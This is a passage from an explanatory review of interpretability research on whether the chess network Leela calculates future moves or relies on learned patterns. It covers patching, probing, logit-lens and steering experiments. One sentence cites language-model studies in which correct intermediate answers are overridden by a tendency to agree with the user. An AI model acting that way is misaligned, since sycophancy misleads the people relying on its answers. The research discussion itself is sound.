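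Part of the disagreement is about definitions. p.b. defines look-ahead as a general procedure that takes a predicted move, works out the resulting position and assesses it. Such a procedure would also work on combinations that never occurred in training. A network could therefore meet Jenner's broader definition without meeting p.b.'s.

### How a pattern could form in training

In p.b.'s account, the network first learns that a knight move to g6 is often good when the black king is on h8, a white queen or bishop covers g8, and a rook or queen is ready to move to the h-file. This coarse rule is right often enough to reduce the training loss, but it has exceptions. A black bishop on d2 can drop back to h6 to block the rook's check, and a black knight on g2 can capture the rook on h4.

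The network could learn these exceptions through the training loss from the first section. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the coarse rule gives the knight move a probability of 0.60. In a position with the bishop on d2, the search behind the training data finds the block on h6 and gives the knight move only 2% of its visits. The gradient on that move's logit is 0.60 − 0.02 = 0.58, so the update lowers the logit. In a position without the bishop, the search might give the move 90% of its visits, so the gradient is −0.30 and the update raises the logit. The coarse rule cannot fit both positions, so the loss keeps falling only if the network's output starts to depend on whether the bishop is there.

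After many such corrections, the network has learned which board features correlate with the results the search calculated. It therefore outputs a high probability when the sacrifice works and a low one when it fails, without ever evaluating the position after the capture.

The weakness of this kind of learning is that the network needs examples of each exception. If no training position had contained a piece that could block the rook's check, p.b. expects that the network would still recommend the sacrifice against a bishop on d2. It might do so even if another part of the network had already computed that the bishop can reach h6. A network with p.b.'s kind of look-ahead would evaluate the position after the rook move, detect the block and reject the sacrifice. The two networks would behave differently only in positions unlike those in training, and the Lichess puzzles may contain few of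 these because they come from ordinary games between people.

Human players give p.b. another reason to take patterns seriously. In a blitz game, where each player has only a few minutes, p.b. would play the knight move instantly after checking that the conditions hold. Calculation feels different to p.b. because it takes effort to move the pieces one at a time in the mind. If people can recognise a three-move tactic at a glance, a network trained on millions of games could plausibly do the same.

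### The three experiments as evidence of patterns

A pattern network would also need to store information at h4. The conditions that p.b. lists concern whether the rook can reach h4, whether a black piece guards it, and whether anything can come between h4 and the king. The network has to combine these facts somewhere, and h4 is a natural place because attention heads that follow piece movements already connect it to the relevant squares. Patching h4 with activations from a position where the tactic fails removes the information that the conditions hold, so the probability of the knight move drops.

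The method for choosing altered positions does not favour look-ahead over patterns either. A bishop on d2 could easily pass Jenner and colleagues' filter, because the small network may have learned the coarse rule without the exception. In the knight puzzle, the selected change was on h6, where p.b.'s bishop would block the check.

The attention head L12H12, which often carries information from h4 to g6, could also be part of a learned pattern. The result computed at h4 must reach one of the two squares that determine the knight move's logit, whether that result represents a rook move or records that a condition is met. A network that recognizes patterns would need the same connection to combine two parts of a configuration.

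The piece movement heads are harder to explain as learned patterns. Blocking them hurt performance in puzzles whose lines continued after the 3rd move, so a pattern would have to include what a rook could do after reaching h4. This is possible, since p.b. accepts that Leela has general circuits for computing whether a piece on one square can reach another. But the more of these later possibilities a pattern includes, the less it resembles a stored picture of the board.

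Jenner replied that the attention heads seem to be used in a broad range of positions. L12H12 connects the squares of the 1st and 3rd moves wherever they are on the board. If Leela had learned each tactic separately, one might expect separate components for each. This is the best argument against the simplest version of the pattern account, although it doesn't show that Leela learned a general procedure. L12H12 does this mainly when the opponent recaptures on the square of the first move, so it seems to be used in a large family of tactics rather than in tactics generally.

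The probe that predicts the target square of the third move with 92% accuracy distinguishes the accounts even less, because it does not show how Leela identifies that square. If Leela recognises a configuration that ends in mate on h4, then h4 is part of what it has recognised, and a classifier can read it from the activations.

In Filan's interview *Erik Jenner on Learned Look-Ahead* (2024), Jenner said his team could think of no explanation for the large effects of some interventions except that the network considers future moves, but he conceded that it is hard to rule out others. The pattern account is another possible explanation, but p.b. proposed it after seeing the results, so its fit with them is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be.

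According to p.b., patching and probing cannot distinguish look-ahead from learned multi-move patterns, even in principle. Leela solves the puzzles, so the necessary information must be somewhere in the network, and the question is how it got there. Patching and probing locate that information without showing the full computation that produced it.

### A test with composed chess problems

Later in 2024, p.b. tried a different approach, using Leela's value head to distinguish between two reasons the policy head might choose the first move of a mating combination. If Leela chooses the move because it has calculated the mate, the value head should also predict a win. If it chooses the move because the position resembles others where such moves succeed, the predicted chance of winning might be moderate or even low.

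The test required positions that are hard to solve from experience. Composers design chess problems to be hard to guess, and their positions look unlike those from normal games. The website of Schwalbe, the German association for chess composition, supplied 193,704 problems. After p.b. removed those with invented rules and checked the solutions with the engine Stockfish, 54,424 valid problems remained. White moves first and wins in all of them.

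Many of the valid problems were still unsuitable. In a typical composed problem, White has an overwhelming advantage and the challenge is to find the fastest mate, which Leela never learned to look for. Only 1,895, about 3.5%, had a single winning first move. Of these, 1,274 were forced mates in fewer than ten moves. In chess problems, a move by each side counts as one move, but the two are counted separately in this report, so a mate in two is three moves here.

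Leela chose the correct first move in slightly more than half of the 1,895 problems, which p.b. calls "pretty amazing". It solved the deeper mates more often than the shallow ones, whereas people and search programs generally become less accurate as mates get longer. Its average predicted chance of winning was about 40% at every depth for the mates it solved, and about 30% for those it missed.

The predicted chance of winning also depended strongly on material, the total value of each side's pieces. Among the solved problems, the average prediction fell to around zero when White was far enough behind in material, even though White had a forced win in all of them.

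These results count against calculation because a forced mate makes the rest of the position irrelevant. A player who sees a mate in three no longer cares about being a queen down. That player might be unsure about a long mate, which offers more chances to overlook a defence, but should be nearly certain about a short one. Leela's estimates are not nearly certain for short mates, and they do not fall as the mates get longer. According to p.b., they look more like a general sense that the position contains attacking chances, which Leela has not combined into a particular winning line.

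A rough calculation shows how much look-ahead the averages leave room for. Suppose that whenever Leela works out the mate, its predicted chance of winning is 100%, and that on the other solved problems it averages 30%, as on the unsolved ones. If q is the share of solved problems in which it works out the mate, then

100q + 30(1 − q) = 40

and q is 1/7, or about 14%. If working out the mate raised the estimate only to 70%, q would be 25%. Even these shares assume that the whole difference comes from seeing the mate. It may come partly from other differences between the solved and unsolved problems, as p.b. points out.

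The accuracy finding is weaker evidence than the finding about predicted wins. To explain the better results on deep mates, p.b. suggests that the composer of a short problem has few moves in which to show an idea, so the first move has to be especially surprising. If so, accuracy would be lower on short problems for reasons unrelated to the length of the calculation. This does not explain why the predicted chance of winning is equally low on the short mates that Leela does solve. A mate in two is no longer than the lines in which Jenner and colleagues found evidence of look-ahead, so if the same mechanism had solved these problems, it would probably have raised the estimate.

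However, as Sandmann and colleagues describe, the two heads have different training targets. The policy head learns to predict the move that a search would examine most, and the value head learns to predict how the game ends. White usually loses when a queen down, so Leela could find the correct move in such a position and still give White little chance of winning, without either head malfunctioning. This fits p.b.'s claim that finding the right move doesn't require seeing the mate, but it also means that the value head is an imperfect measure of what the policy head used to choose the move.

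Jenner and colleagues later added value-head results to their paper. Disabling the attention head L12H12 lowered the log-odds of a win by 0.49, which would take an estimate of 50% to about 38%. They regard L12H12 as equally important for the move and the evaluation. On their puzzles, then, the information that supports the move also supports the evaluation. This supports p.b.'s assumption that the two should normally go together. It also suggests that Leela may process the composed problems differently from the Lichess puzzles, which is close to what Jenner argued in reply.

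### Jenner's reply and what each side conceded

Jenner thought the composed problems were too hard. He suspected that Leela doesn't really solve many of them and gets the first move right partly by luck, because the move looks natural even to a player who hasn't understood why it wins. A network that had not found the mate should then predict a low chance of winning, and that prediction would be little evidence about positions in which Leela does find the tactic.

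His own team had used the small network to filter out puzzles that could easily be solved by luck, so Leela's success on the rest is better evidence that it has detected something non-obvious. The composed problems were not filtered this way. They also didn't need to have a predictable reply, so Leela would probably have had to account for several defences in many of them.

In his reply, Jenner predicted that the small network would give the correct first moves in p.b.'s set a non-trivial probability and that Leela would be much less confident on them than on his own puzzles. He also expected Leela to get some of the later moves wrong even after finding the first, and patching and ablation to have smaller effects. He offered to check these predictions if p.b. shared the problems.

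The objection weakens the test as evidence about the filtered Lichess puzzles, but it also implies that heuristics are powerful. If Leela solves half of a set of difficult problems by choosing natural-looking moves, then heuristics can find many moves that people find by calculation. A correct answer on a hard problem is therefore poor evidence of look-ahead unless there is independent reason to think that heuristics would fail. The small network provides such a reason only for heuristics simple enough for it to have learned.

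p.b. replied that filtering with a weaker network had been part of the original plan, but the worry was that critics would call the selection adversarial. If the filter keeps only puzzles that a small network fails, a larger network's failures on them might show only that the two networks share weaknesses. This is a reasonable concern for a test meant to show what Leela cannot do. It applies less to Jenner and colleagues, who had the opposite aim and kept only puzzles that Leela solves. A second set, taken from Lichess games, was also available, and p.b. mentioned possibly repeating the analysis on it.

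The two then discussed how to recognise an algorithm in a trained network. A network that relies on patterns improves by storing more of them, whereas a search procedure needs less stored knowledge. So p.b. expects that a network that learns to search will at some point in training discard many of its stored patterns, because the general procedure has made them unnecessary. Small networks trained on toy tasks sometimes show such a change, known as grokking, when they first memorise their training examples and learn to generalise much later. In p.b.'s view, this does not happen in Leela.

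Jenner agreed that Leela is probably below any such turning point and expected most of its parameters to store knowledge and patterns. But he saw no natural boundary between a table that lists a move for every position and an exhaustive search with no heuristics. Leela is far from both, and he could not say where between them it lies, so he preferred to argue for particular structures inside the network rather than say how much of its play is reasoning.

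By the end, the remaining disagreement was fairly narrow. Jenner called it "quite plausible" that look-ahead explains only a small part of Leela's strength. p.b. thought the results were also consistent with a mixture in which patterns account for most of Leela's strength and look-ahead occasionally helps, and they had barely changed p.b.'s prior opinion. Clearly proving that Leela lacks look-ahead would require control over its training data or much better tools for examining the network. However, p.b. maintained that the test rules out deliberate calculation as a substantial part of Leela's success on puzzles. Jenner objected to "ruling out" because the composed problems are as specialised a selection as his own. His objection seems right, because 1,895 unusual positions can't establish how Leela handles the many tactics that resemble its training data.

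Jenner and colleagues were also defending a different claim from p.b.'s. They had claimed only that Leela looks ahead along one line, while p.b. used "search" to mean deliberately going through possible outcomes. The low estimates on composed problems are fairly good evidence that Leela lacks a reliable general search, but much weaker evidence against a limited form of look-ahead that works in familiar kinds of tactics.

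### Heuristics in other networks

Studies of AlphaZero give some independent reason to expect a large store of chess knowledge. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) tested whether they could read human chess concepts from the network's activations. They defined a concept as any function that assigns a number to a position. For example, one function gives 1 if the player to move has both bishops and 0 otherwise. Other concepts, such as mobility, king safety and threats, came from Stockfish 8's evaluation function, and the team wrote 116 more for features like forks, pins and pawn structure.

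The researchers trained linear probes for each concept on positions from 100,000 games in a chess database, at every layer and at many stages of the network's training. Because these probes might succeed by using information already obvious in the input, the researchers trained others directly on the board. Many concepts were easier to predict from the internal activations than from the board, so the network had partly computed them. The match was incomplete, which suggests that AlphaZero's features resemble the human concepts but are not identical to them.

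McGrath and colleagues also tried to predict the network's value estimate from a set of these concepts. Early in training, material was the main predictor, and king safety and mobility became important only relatively late. This resembles the refinement p.b. describes, in which a coarse rule comes first and subtler conditions follow. It also makes Leela's low estimates in positions where it is far behind in material less surprising, although McGrath and colleagues studied a different, convolutional network.

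But a probe for king safety cannot detect a represented future move, so the study by McGrath and colleagues could not have found look-ahead even if it was there. They aimed to capture the "intuitive" side of AlphaZero's play and set aside the external search's calculations. They also acknowledge that their probes measure correlation and not what causes a move.

In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for concepts in AlphaZero that people did not already have. They represented each concept as a direction in the network's activations, kept those they could teach to another AI system, and gave four leading grandmasters puzzles that illustrated them. Each concept was meant to explain a plan. If a single direction can correspond to a multi-move plan, a network could detect the plan as a feature of the current position, much as p.b. suggests. However,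 the researchers also showed the grandmasters parts of AlphaZero's search tree as explanation, so the plans are not evidence of what the network can do without search. Jenner and colleagues note that the study did not specifically examine search or look-ahead.

Evidence for heuristics also comes from language models. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin and colleagues (2024) found that these models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", many simple rules that each favour certain answers. One neuron promotes outputs such as 5, 005 and 905. They classified it under two rules, one for results that fit the pattern 005 and one for results between 4 and 6. No such rule can solve a sum alone, but many together can single out the right answer.

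The language models came to rely on many partial rules for arithmetic, even though it has a short, exact procedure that children learn at school. So training doesn't always produce a general algorithm, even when one exists and would be more reliable. The comparison with chess is loose, because language models learn mostly from text, while Leela learned to reproduce the results of a search. Chess also has far more combinations than stored patterns could cover. By p.b.'s account, almost every deep combination is new, and pattern recognition alone would never find one. If so, Leela's success at finding the first moves of long mates would have to come from those moves looking promising before anyone has worked out the rest.

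## The case that look-ahead exists but is overruled

The arguments so far mostly concern puzzles that Leela solves. In a paper posted in August 2025 and since revised, Sandmann and colleagues studied puzzles that it gets wrong. They read a move from every layer of the network and found thousands of puzzles in which the correct move ranks first at some layer but not in the final output. They argue that look-ahead finds the winning line in these positions and that a learned preference for safe play then overrules it. If so, we can't predict the network's move from evidence of look-ahead inside it, or conclude from a wrong move that look-ahead failed.

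### Reading a move from every layer

The logit lens skips what the later layers would add but keeps their rescaling steps. In T82, each attention or feed-forward step turns the activations h of a square into

LayerNorm(k·h + f(h))

Here f(h) is the output of the attention or feed-forward step, and k is a constant of about 2.34. LayerNorm brings the 768 numbers to a standard mean and spread, then multiplies each by a learned factor. When f(h) is zero, k has no effect, because LayerNorm divides by the spread. A skipped step therefore only renormalises the numbers and applies the learned factors. The lens also leaves out the constants that later LayerNorm steps would add, but keeping them changes the share of puzzles solved by at most 2.7 percentage points at any layer.

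A common alternative is to train a small translator for each layer to reproduce the network's final output. Sandmann and colleagues point out that this training penalises any disagreement between a layer and the output, and they wanted to study that disagreement.

To check that the decoded moves were meaningful, they held a tournament between the policies from the input, each intermediate layer and the final output. Each pair played 200 standard openings twice, swapping colours, and each policy always made its top-ranked move. They also ran each policy as a bot on Lichess. Layer numbers start at 0, so layer 13 is the second to last.

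| Policy read from | Input | Layer 0 | Layer 5 | Layer 10 | Layer 11 | Layer 12 | Layer 13 | Final output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament rating | 351 | 609 | 993 | 1082 | 1117 | 1356 | 1670 | 2268 |
| Lichess rapid rating | 492 | 617 | 871 | 1008 | 1072 | 1324 | 1637 | 2237 |

In the tournament, ratings rise by about 640 points up to layer 5, by only about 90 over the next five layers, and by nearly 1,200 over the remaining layers. The last layer adds about 600, which by the usual rating formula means the final policy would score about 97% against the policy from layer 13. The Lichess ratings rise in the same way, but they are rough because the bots played only other bots and the weakest had few suitable opponents.

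A typical intermediate layer concentrates its probability about as much as the final output does, but on different moves. On 10,000 positions from games between chess engines, Sandmann and colleagues compared each layer's ranking of the moves with the final one using Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings agree on every pair of moves, −1 if they disagree on every pair, and about 0 if they are unrelated. τ stays low until about layer 12 and then rises sharply. Meanwhile the entropy, which measures how evenly the probability spreads over the moves, hardly changes.

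### Forgotten puzzles

Sandmann and colleagues call a puzzle forgotten if the correct first move is the top choice at some intermediate layer but not in the final output. To find such puzzles, they first filtered the same Lichess puzzles as Jenner and colleagues, also using the small network but with slightly stricter thresholds. The small network had to give the correct first move a probability below 5% and the reply a probability above 70%.

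They also required the full network to give more than 50% probability to each of the player's later moves, once the preceding correct moves had been played. This left 8,648 forgotten puzzles, compared with 23,601 puzzles that Leela solves and that passed similar filters.

One of them is the mate in two used earlier as the example of ablation. The solution begins with a queen sacrifice on f1, capturing with check. Leela gives this move a probability of 88% at layer 12, 31% at layer 13 and 6% in the final output. It gives a higher final probability to retreating the queen to c8, after which its own value head puts its chance of losing at 98.9%.

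The solution involves a sacrifice in 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles, meaning the player's material balance falls below its starting value at some point in the line. The correct first move is a check in 76.9% and a capture in 77.9%, but Leela replaces it with a quiet move in 68.3%. The line ends in checkmate in 45.6% of the puzzles, and about half of those are mates in two.

The share of sacrifices is so high partly because the filters favour them. In a general set of 10,000 Lichess puzzles without these filters, 57% of forgotten puzzles involve a sacrifice, against 26% of solved ones. So the link with sacrifices is real, but weaker than it appears from the 87.3% figure.

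Much of the reversal happens at the end of the network. In 63.4% of forgotten puzzles, the correct move still ranks first after the last attention step, so the last feed-forward step must have displaced it. That step produces a far larger output than the feed-forward steps before it.

### Look-ahead in the forgotten puzzles

One possible explanation is that look-ahead fails in these positions. To test this, Sandmann and colleagues repeated the patching, ablation and probing experiments on them. Leela already gives the correct move a low probability in forgotten puzzles, so instead of using the original 10% criterion for altered positions, they required the move's log-odds to fall by at least 1. Further exclusions left 5,597 puzzles suitable for patching.

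As in solved puzzles, the 3rd move target square matters more than ordinary squares in the middle and late layers, and its effect fades after layer 11. The researchers counted look-ahead as present in a puzzle if patching this square lowered the log-odds by more than the 95th percentile of the effect of the same patch on a random square. By this standard, look-ahead was present in 85.9% of the puzzles. If the square were no more important than a random one, about 5% would qualify.

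The effects are somewhat smaller in forgotten puzzles than in solved ones. Sandmann and colleagues attribute this to the correct move's lower starting probability, which leaves its log-odds less room to fall. Their figures make this plausible. The correct move has a median final probability of 15.9% in forgotten puzzles and 79.5% in solved ones, and even irrelevant moves in their printed examples keep about 0.2%. Falling to 0.2% would lower the move's log-odds by about 4.5 from 15.9%, but by about 7.6 from 79.5%.

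On the forgotten puzzles, probes identified the 3rd move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on solved puzzles. Probes on a network with random parameters also did worse on the forgotten puzzles, so some of the gap probably reflects harder positions. However, Leela's output does not contain the correct first move on these puzzles, so the researchers had to give the probe that move's target square. The result therefore shows that the follow-up can be read from the activations when the probe is given the target square of the sacrifice.

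The most direct test used the 2,068 puzzles in which patching showed look-ahead and the correct move still led at layer 13. Sandmann and colleagues cut the one connection in L12H12 that runs from the 3rd move target square to the 1st. In 29.9% of these puzzles, the correct move then lost first place at layer 13. Cutting the head's other 4,095 connections together did so in 9.8%, and cutting only the strongest of them did so in 5.8%. The controls displace the correct move this often because it usually leads narrowly, with a median probability of 39%.

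When L12H12 loses this connection, L13H3, one of several other heads that Cruz had identified, partly takes over. With both connections cut, the correct move dropped from first place in 44.4% of the puzzles, compared with 7.5% in the corresponding control. Sandmann and colleagues consider such figures lower bounds, because the same information could also reach the first square by other routes.

### Measuring and reversing the preference for safety

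If look-ahead still works, something else must displace the correct move. To look for it, Sandmann and colleagues measured which properties of a position each layer's moves tend to improve. They took the properties from Stockfish 8's handwritten evaluation, as McGrath and colleagues had done for AlphaZero. For a property c and a move m that leads from position s to position s′, the change is Δc(m) = c(s′) − c(s). A layer's concept preference is the average change, weighted by the probability π(m) that the layer gives to each move:

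Δc = Σ π(m) · Δc(m)

As an invented example, suppose a check lowers the player's king safety by 20 centipawns (hundredths of a pawn) and a king move raises it by 30. A layer that gives the check a probability of 70% and the king move 30% has a preference of 0.7 × (−20) + 0.3 × 30 = −5. If the final output reverses the probabilities, its preference is 0.3 × (−20) + 0.7 × 30 = +15.

On 10,000 positions from engine games, the early and middle layers gave more weight to moves that create threats and expose the opponent's king. The late layers shifted towards moves that protect the player's own king and reduce the opponent's threats. Playing strength rises steeply in those same late layers, so for ordinary positions the shift may simply be part of playing better. The measurement is also based only on the position after one move, before the opponent has replied.

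To find out whether the shift causes the forgetting, the researchers changed the activations directly, a technique called steering. They computed the gradient of the final concept preference with respect to the activations at a chosen layer. This is the direction in which a small change would increase the preference fastest. They averaged it over all squares of 10,000 positions from engine games and scaled the result to length one. Calling this vector v, and the average length of an activation vector at that layer n, the intervention is

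h′ = h + α · n · v

A negative α reduces the preference. The same vector goes to all 64 squares in every position, so it contains no information about the particular puzzle. The best setting, α = −0.5 at layer 13, reduced the weight on countering the opponent's threats. This is a large change, because the added vector is half as long as an average activation vector.

Sandmann and colleagues chose the strength on a random half of the 10,000 general puzzles and measured the effect on the other half, repeating this for 200 random splits. The share of puzzles solved rose from 88.6% to 92.4%. Across all 10,000, Leela solved 519 additional puzzles with this setting but failed 129 that it had previously solved, about 1.5% of its earlier successes. It also solved 71.7% of the separate set of forgotten puzzles, after the researchers removed 53 duplicates. Leela had previously failed every puzzle in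 that set, so this figure can't show whether the setting makes it fail puzzles it used to solve.

As a control, the researchers repeated the procedure with 50 random directions, choosing the best strength for each in the same way. On average, these did much worse than the safety-related concepts. When the researchers used the data to select the concept, layer and strength together, a safety-related concept came out best in all 200 splits. So a push of similar size in any direction is not enough to produce the result, and the result does not depend on one lucky choice of setting.

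### What the training objective asks for

Leela learned to match the results of search, not to solve puzzles. Search might therefore have favored the quiet move in these positions too, which would make the final output correct by the standard of Leela's training. Sandmann and colleagues tested this by running the search on each forgotten puzzle with the settings used to generate T82's training data.

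The search gave the correct move 93.1% of its visits on average and visited it most in 99.4% of the puzzles. Measured by the policy head's training loss, layer 13 was closer to this distribution of visits than the final output was in 77.5% of the puzzles. If these positions had occurred in training, the objective would therefore have favoured the correct move. The searches T82 actually learned from used an earlier model and may have found fewer of these moves than a search using T82's evaluations, but the margin is large enough that this probably makes little difference to the conclusion.

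Training could still produce a last layer that worsens the output on these puzzles, because training reduces the average loss over all positions. On forgotten puzzles, the last layer raises the mean cross-entropy from 1.716 to 2.223, an increase of about 0.51. On solved puzzles, it lowers the mean from 1.026 to 0.523, a decrease of about 0.50. There are nearly three times as many solved puzzles, so the last layer reduces the total loss even on these difficult positions. The comparison is biased because the final output's own success decides which set a puzzle belongs to, but it shows how a layer that helps on average can consistently hurt in a minority of cases.

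The full engine usually recovers the solution because it evaluates the position after the sacrifice. Sandmann and colleagues compared the normal engine with one that takes its move probabilities from layer 13 and its evaluations from the full network. The table shows the share of forgotten puzzles in which each engine plays the correct first move within a given search budget.

| Positions searched | 1 | 8 | 32 | 128 | 800 | 2,048 |
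|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities from the final output | 0.0% | 53.7% | 78.3% | 92.0% | 97.8% | 99.1% |
| Probabilities from layer 13 | 43.7% | 75.3% | 86.4% | 94.8% | 98.6% | 99.3% |

With the last layer, finding the solution takes more search, but a search of normal length rarely misses it. On solved puzzles, the version that uses layer 13 starts at 76.7% and reaches 98.6% with a budget of eight positions, so the last layer's advantage there is also mostly limited to very short searches.

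### Did the network compute the move it dropped?

Sandmann and colleagues describe the decoded moves as solutions that the network computed through look-ahead, but a move can rank first at a layer for simpler reasons. In the mate in two, the queen sacrifice already leads after layer 0 with 46% probability, when the squares have exchanged information only once. Three other queen captures share almost all the remaining probability, and all three lose. At this layer, the lens seems to reflect a general preference for capturing with the queen, and the winning move happens to be one of those captures. In two of the other five forgotten puzzles that the paper prints in full, the correct capture also leads at layer 0.

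The later layers of the same example look more like calculation. Between layers 11 and 12, the sacrifice rises from 60% to 88%, while a losing queen capture on h2 falls from 23% to 3%. The network separates the sound sacrifice from the unsound one in the layer that contains L12H12. An early preference for captures would not explain another example, in which a pawn check that wins the queen leads only at layer 13, with 42%, before dropping to 11%.

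Selecting puzzles in which any intermediate layer ranks the correct move first also lets in coincidences. Suppose a position has four tempting captures, one of which wins, and three layers each rank one of the four first, independently and at random. The chance that at least one layer ranks the winning capture first is 1 − (3/4)³, or about 58%. Real layers are not independent, but their rankings change enough for some correct moves to rank first briefly without any look-ahead.

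The requirement that Leela find the later moves doesn't exclude such cases, because Leela has to give the mating move more than 50% probability only after the sacrifice and the reply have been played. Finding a mate in one is much easier than foreseeing it two moves earlier. In 97.0% of forgotten puzzles, the value head prefers the position after the correct move to the position after Leela's choice. This doesn't exclude such cases either, because the value head evaluates each position in a separate forward pass, with the move already played.

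At the puzzle position itself, the value head's average winning probability is only 21.6% on forgotten puzzles, compared with 63.0% on solved ones. Sandmann and colleagues compared this with the average evaluation one move later, weighting each possible move by its probability in the policy head. For forgotten puzzles, this average was 23.0%, and over half of it came from the correct move, which still has a policy probability of 16.9%. The value head therefore behaves as if it were averaging over the moves Leela might play. If the network had calculated a forced win and kept the result, its estimate should be far higher. However, the value head uses the final activations, so whatever displaced the correct move could also have lowered the estimate.

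The best evidence that look-ahead contributed comes from the experiment that cuts connections. Counting puzzles whether or not patching shows look-ahead, 3,781 forgotten puzzles have the correct move ranked first at layer 13. Cutting the connections in both L12H12 and L13H3 removed the move from first place in 32.2% of them, against 8.4% for the control. The 32.2% is about 1,200 puzzles, or 14% of all forgotten puzzles, though some would have changed under the control too. The true share could be higher, since the test cannot detect other routes and reveals little about puzzles in which the move had already lost its lead. But the experiment does not establish that look-ahead produced the intermediate solution in most forgotten puzzles. The information passing through these connections could also come from a learned pattern, as p.b. argued about the original experiments.

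### What the steering changes

Sandmann and colleagues chose the label "safety" for a group of concepts from Stockfish's evaluation, but the moves that replace the solution are often not safe in the ordinary sense. The queen retreat in the mate in two loses. In another example, Leela replaces a winning queen sacrifice on c8 with a queen capture on a7, which is not a quiet move and leaves Leela more than four pawns worse off. The label better fits a different example, in which Leela replaces a winning rook sacrifice with rook moves that keep the position about level.

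A simpler description is that steering makes Leela favour captures, checks and sacrifices. The correct first move is at least one of these in 98.3% of forgotten puzzles, so a general push towards them could recover many solutions without affecting any judgement of danger. Sandmann and colleagues examined this by measuring how strongly each concept separates these moves from other candidates. Concepts that separated them more strongly tended to recover more forgotten puzzles (correlation 0.45). But three of the safety-related concepts recovered more than this trend predicts, with the opponent's threats furthest above it. The safety of the player's own king, the most literal safety concept, was only slightly above the trend and helped only in the last layers.

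An unrelated forum post, *the king token*, shows how easy it is to read too much into such an intervention. Its author noticed unusually large activations for the king in some positions of a chess transformer, and later realised that the king had to move in all of them. Dividing these activations by ten usually lowered the probability of a king move from above 10% to below 1%. This did not show that the activations represented anything subtler than a king move. In Leela's case, the comparison with move types makes such a trivial reading less likely, although "a preference for quiet moves that keep material" may describe the effect as well as "safety" does.

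The gains on the general puzzles may not all be recovered solutions. Steering solved 62.4% of the forgotten puzzles in that set, but also 34.4% of those that no layer had solved. Given the total of 519 puzzles gained, these percentages imply about 280 recovered puzzles and 240 new ones, so nearly half of the additional solutions had never been the top move at any layer. Some of these may have been present in a form the lens could not decode, but a stronger preference for forcing moves would also produce new solutions, because forcing moves are correct unusually often in puzzles.

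Steering at an early layer provides better evidence that the last layer suppresses solutions already present in earlier layers. When Sandmann and colleagues steered at layer 2 towards moves that expose the opponent's king, Leela solved 92.1% of the general puzzles, though it failed 186 that it had solved without steering. In the 240 forgotten puzzles that steering recovered, the correct move's probability stayed close to its unsteered level through the intermediate layers. About three quarters of the gain in log-odds appeared only in the last layer. If steering had mainly helped Leela find better moves, the gain should have appeared earlier.

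### From T82 to other networks

Sandmann and colleagues also applied the lens to four additional Leela networks, with 10 or 15 layers and widths of 256 to 768 numbers per square, and found forgotten puzzles in every one. They found them too in the copy of T82 that Jenner and colleagues had fine-tuned to ignore the game history. But Sandmann and colleagues ran the steering experiments and cut the connections only in T82. In the other networks they showed only that correct moves appear and disappear, and did not test whether look-ahead or a preference for safety explains this.

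All these networks come from the same project and rescale after each step. Many language models rescale before each step, and no Leela network of that type exists for comparison. Sandmann and colleagues therefore acknowledge that they cannot tell whether the effect depends on chess, on this architecture or on something more general. They cite studies of language models in which correct answers are readable at intermediate layers but are then overridden by false examples in the prompt or by a tendency to agree with the user. Those studies make a similar conflict in other networks plausible, but they do not show that the overridden answer came from learned search or look-ahead.

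## How many moves ahead, and whether the network compares lines

Jenner and colleagues followed a single line of play in each puzzle, and only as far as its 3rd move. If Leela does no more than that, it looks ahead along only one short continuation of one candidate move. A search follows a line further when the position requires it and compares candidate moves. Cruz tested Leela for both abilities by extending the patching, probing and ablation experiments to the 5th and 7th moves and designing a test for positions with two good lines. He used the copy of T82 that Jenner and colleagues had fine-tuned to ignore the game history.

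Chess players call a mating line of seven moves, counting both sides, a mate in four. Its last move comes six turns after the one Leela is choosing.

### Sorting the puzzles by square

Jenner and colleagues found that Leela treats same-square puzzles differently from others. Longer lines allow many more combinations of squares, and averaging over all of them could hide such differences. Cruz therefore labels each puzzle with one digit per move. The target square of the 1st move is labeled 1, and each new target square gets the next number.

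In the knight puzzle, the moves land on g6, g6 and h4, so the label is 112. If the moves are instead a white rook to e8 with check, the black king to h7 and the white queen to h5, the label is 123. If the knight puzzle continued with Black capturing the rook on h4 and White giving mate on a third square, its label would be 11223.

Cruz also uses letters to describe patterns that can occur anywhere in a line, with different letters standing for different squares. Each pattern below covers a move by the player, the opponent's reply and the player's next move. The last two columns give his general findings, which have exceptions.

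| Pattern | What happens | Effect of patching the last square | Information L12H12 carries back from the last square |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAC | The opponent captures the piece that just moved, and the player continues elsewhere | Strong | Most |
| ABC | All three moves land on different squares | Moderate | Less |
| ACC | The player captures the piece that just replied | Weak | None |

The five-move puzzles came from the set that Jenner and colleagues had filtered. For seven moves, Cruz assembled about 2,200 new puzzles with looser filters that let the small network give the correct first move a probability of up to 20% and no longer required it to predict the reply. He analysed only labels with at least 50 puzzles.

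### The 5th and 7th moves

Patching the target square of the 5th move noticeably lowered the log-odds of the correct 1st move in most groups of five-move puzzles. The effect was strong for 11223 (ending in AAC), weaker for 11234 (ABC) and barely visible for 11233 (ACC). Patching the 3rd move's target square in three-move puzzles gave the same order, with the largest effect for 112 and the smallest for 122. For the 7th move, the order held only partly, because the effect was about the same for lines ending in AAC and ABC.

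Cruz concludes that Leela probably uses similar mechanisms for the 3rd, 5th and 7th moves. But the effect for ACC may be weak simply because the player can recapture in both the original and the altered position. Patching the recapture square would then change little, even if Leela relies on the recapture.

In puzzles labelled 1123456, the probes become gradually less accurate for each later move by the player. Accuracy for the 7th move is low, only slightly better than on a network with random parameters. Accuracy mostly rises from layer to layer, then drops sharply in the last one. Cruz suggests the drop occurs because the output heads need information about the current move but little about future ones.

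In puzzles labelled 12345, the probes identify the opponent's 4th move less accurately than the player's 5th, although the 5th move is a response to the 4th. This would not be expected if Leela simply played out the line in order. Perhaps the attack often ends on the same square whichever defence the opponent chooses, so Leela can predict the 5th move without predicting the 4th. The choice of puzzles may also contribute, because the filters required the 2nd move to be predictable but not the 4th.

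Cruz places the 7th move near the limit of Leela's look-ahead because patching its target square has only a small effect. The effect may be small partly because of the method. The seven-move puzzles passed a looser filter, and Jenner's team had seen much noisier results before it introduced strict filtering. Patching one square at a time can also miss information spread over several squares, as Cruz acknowledges.

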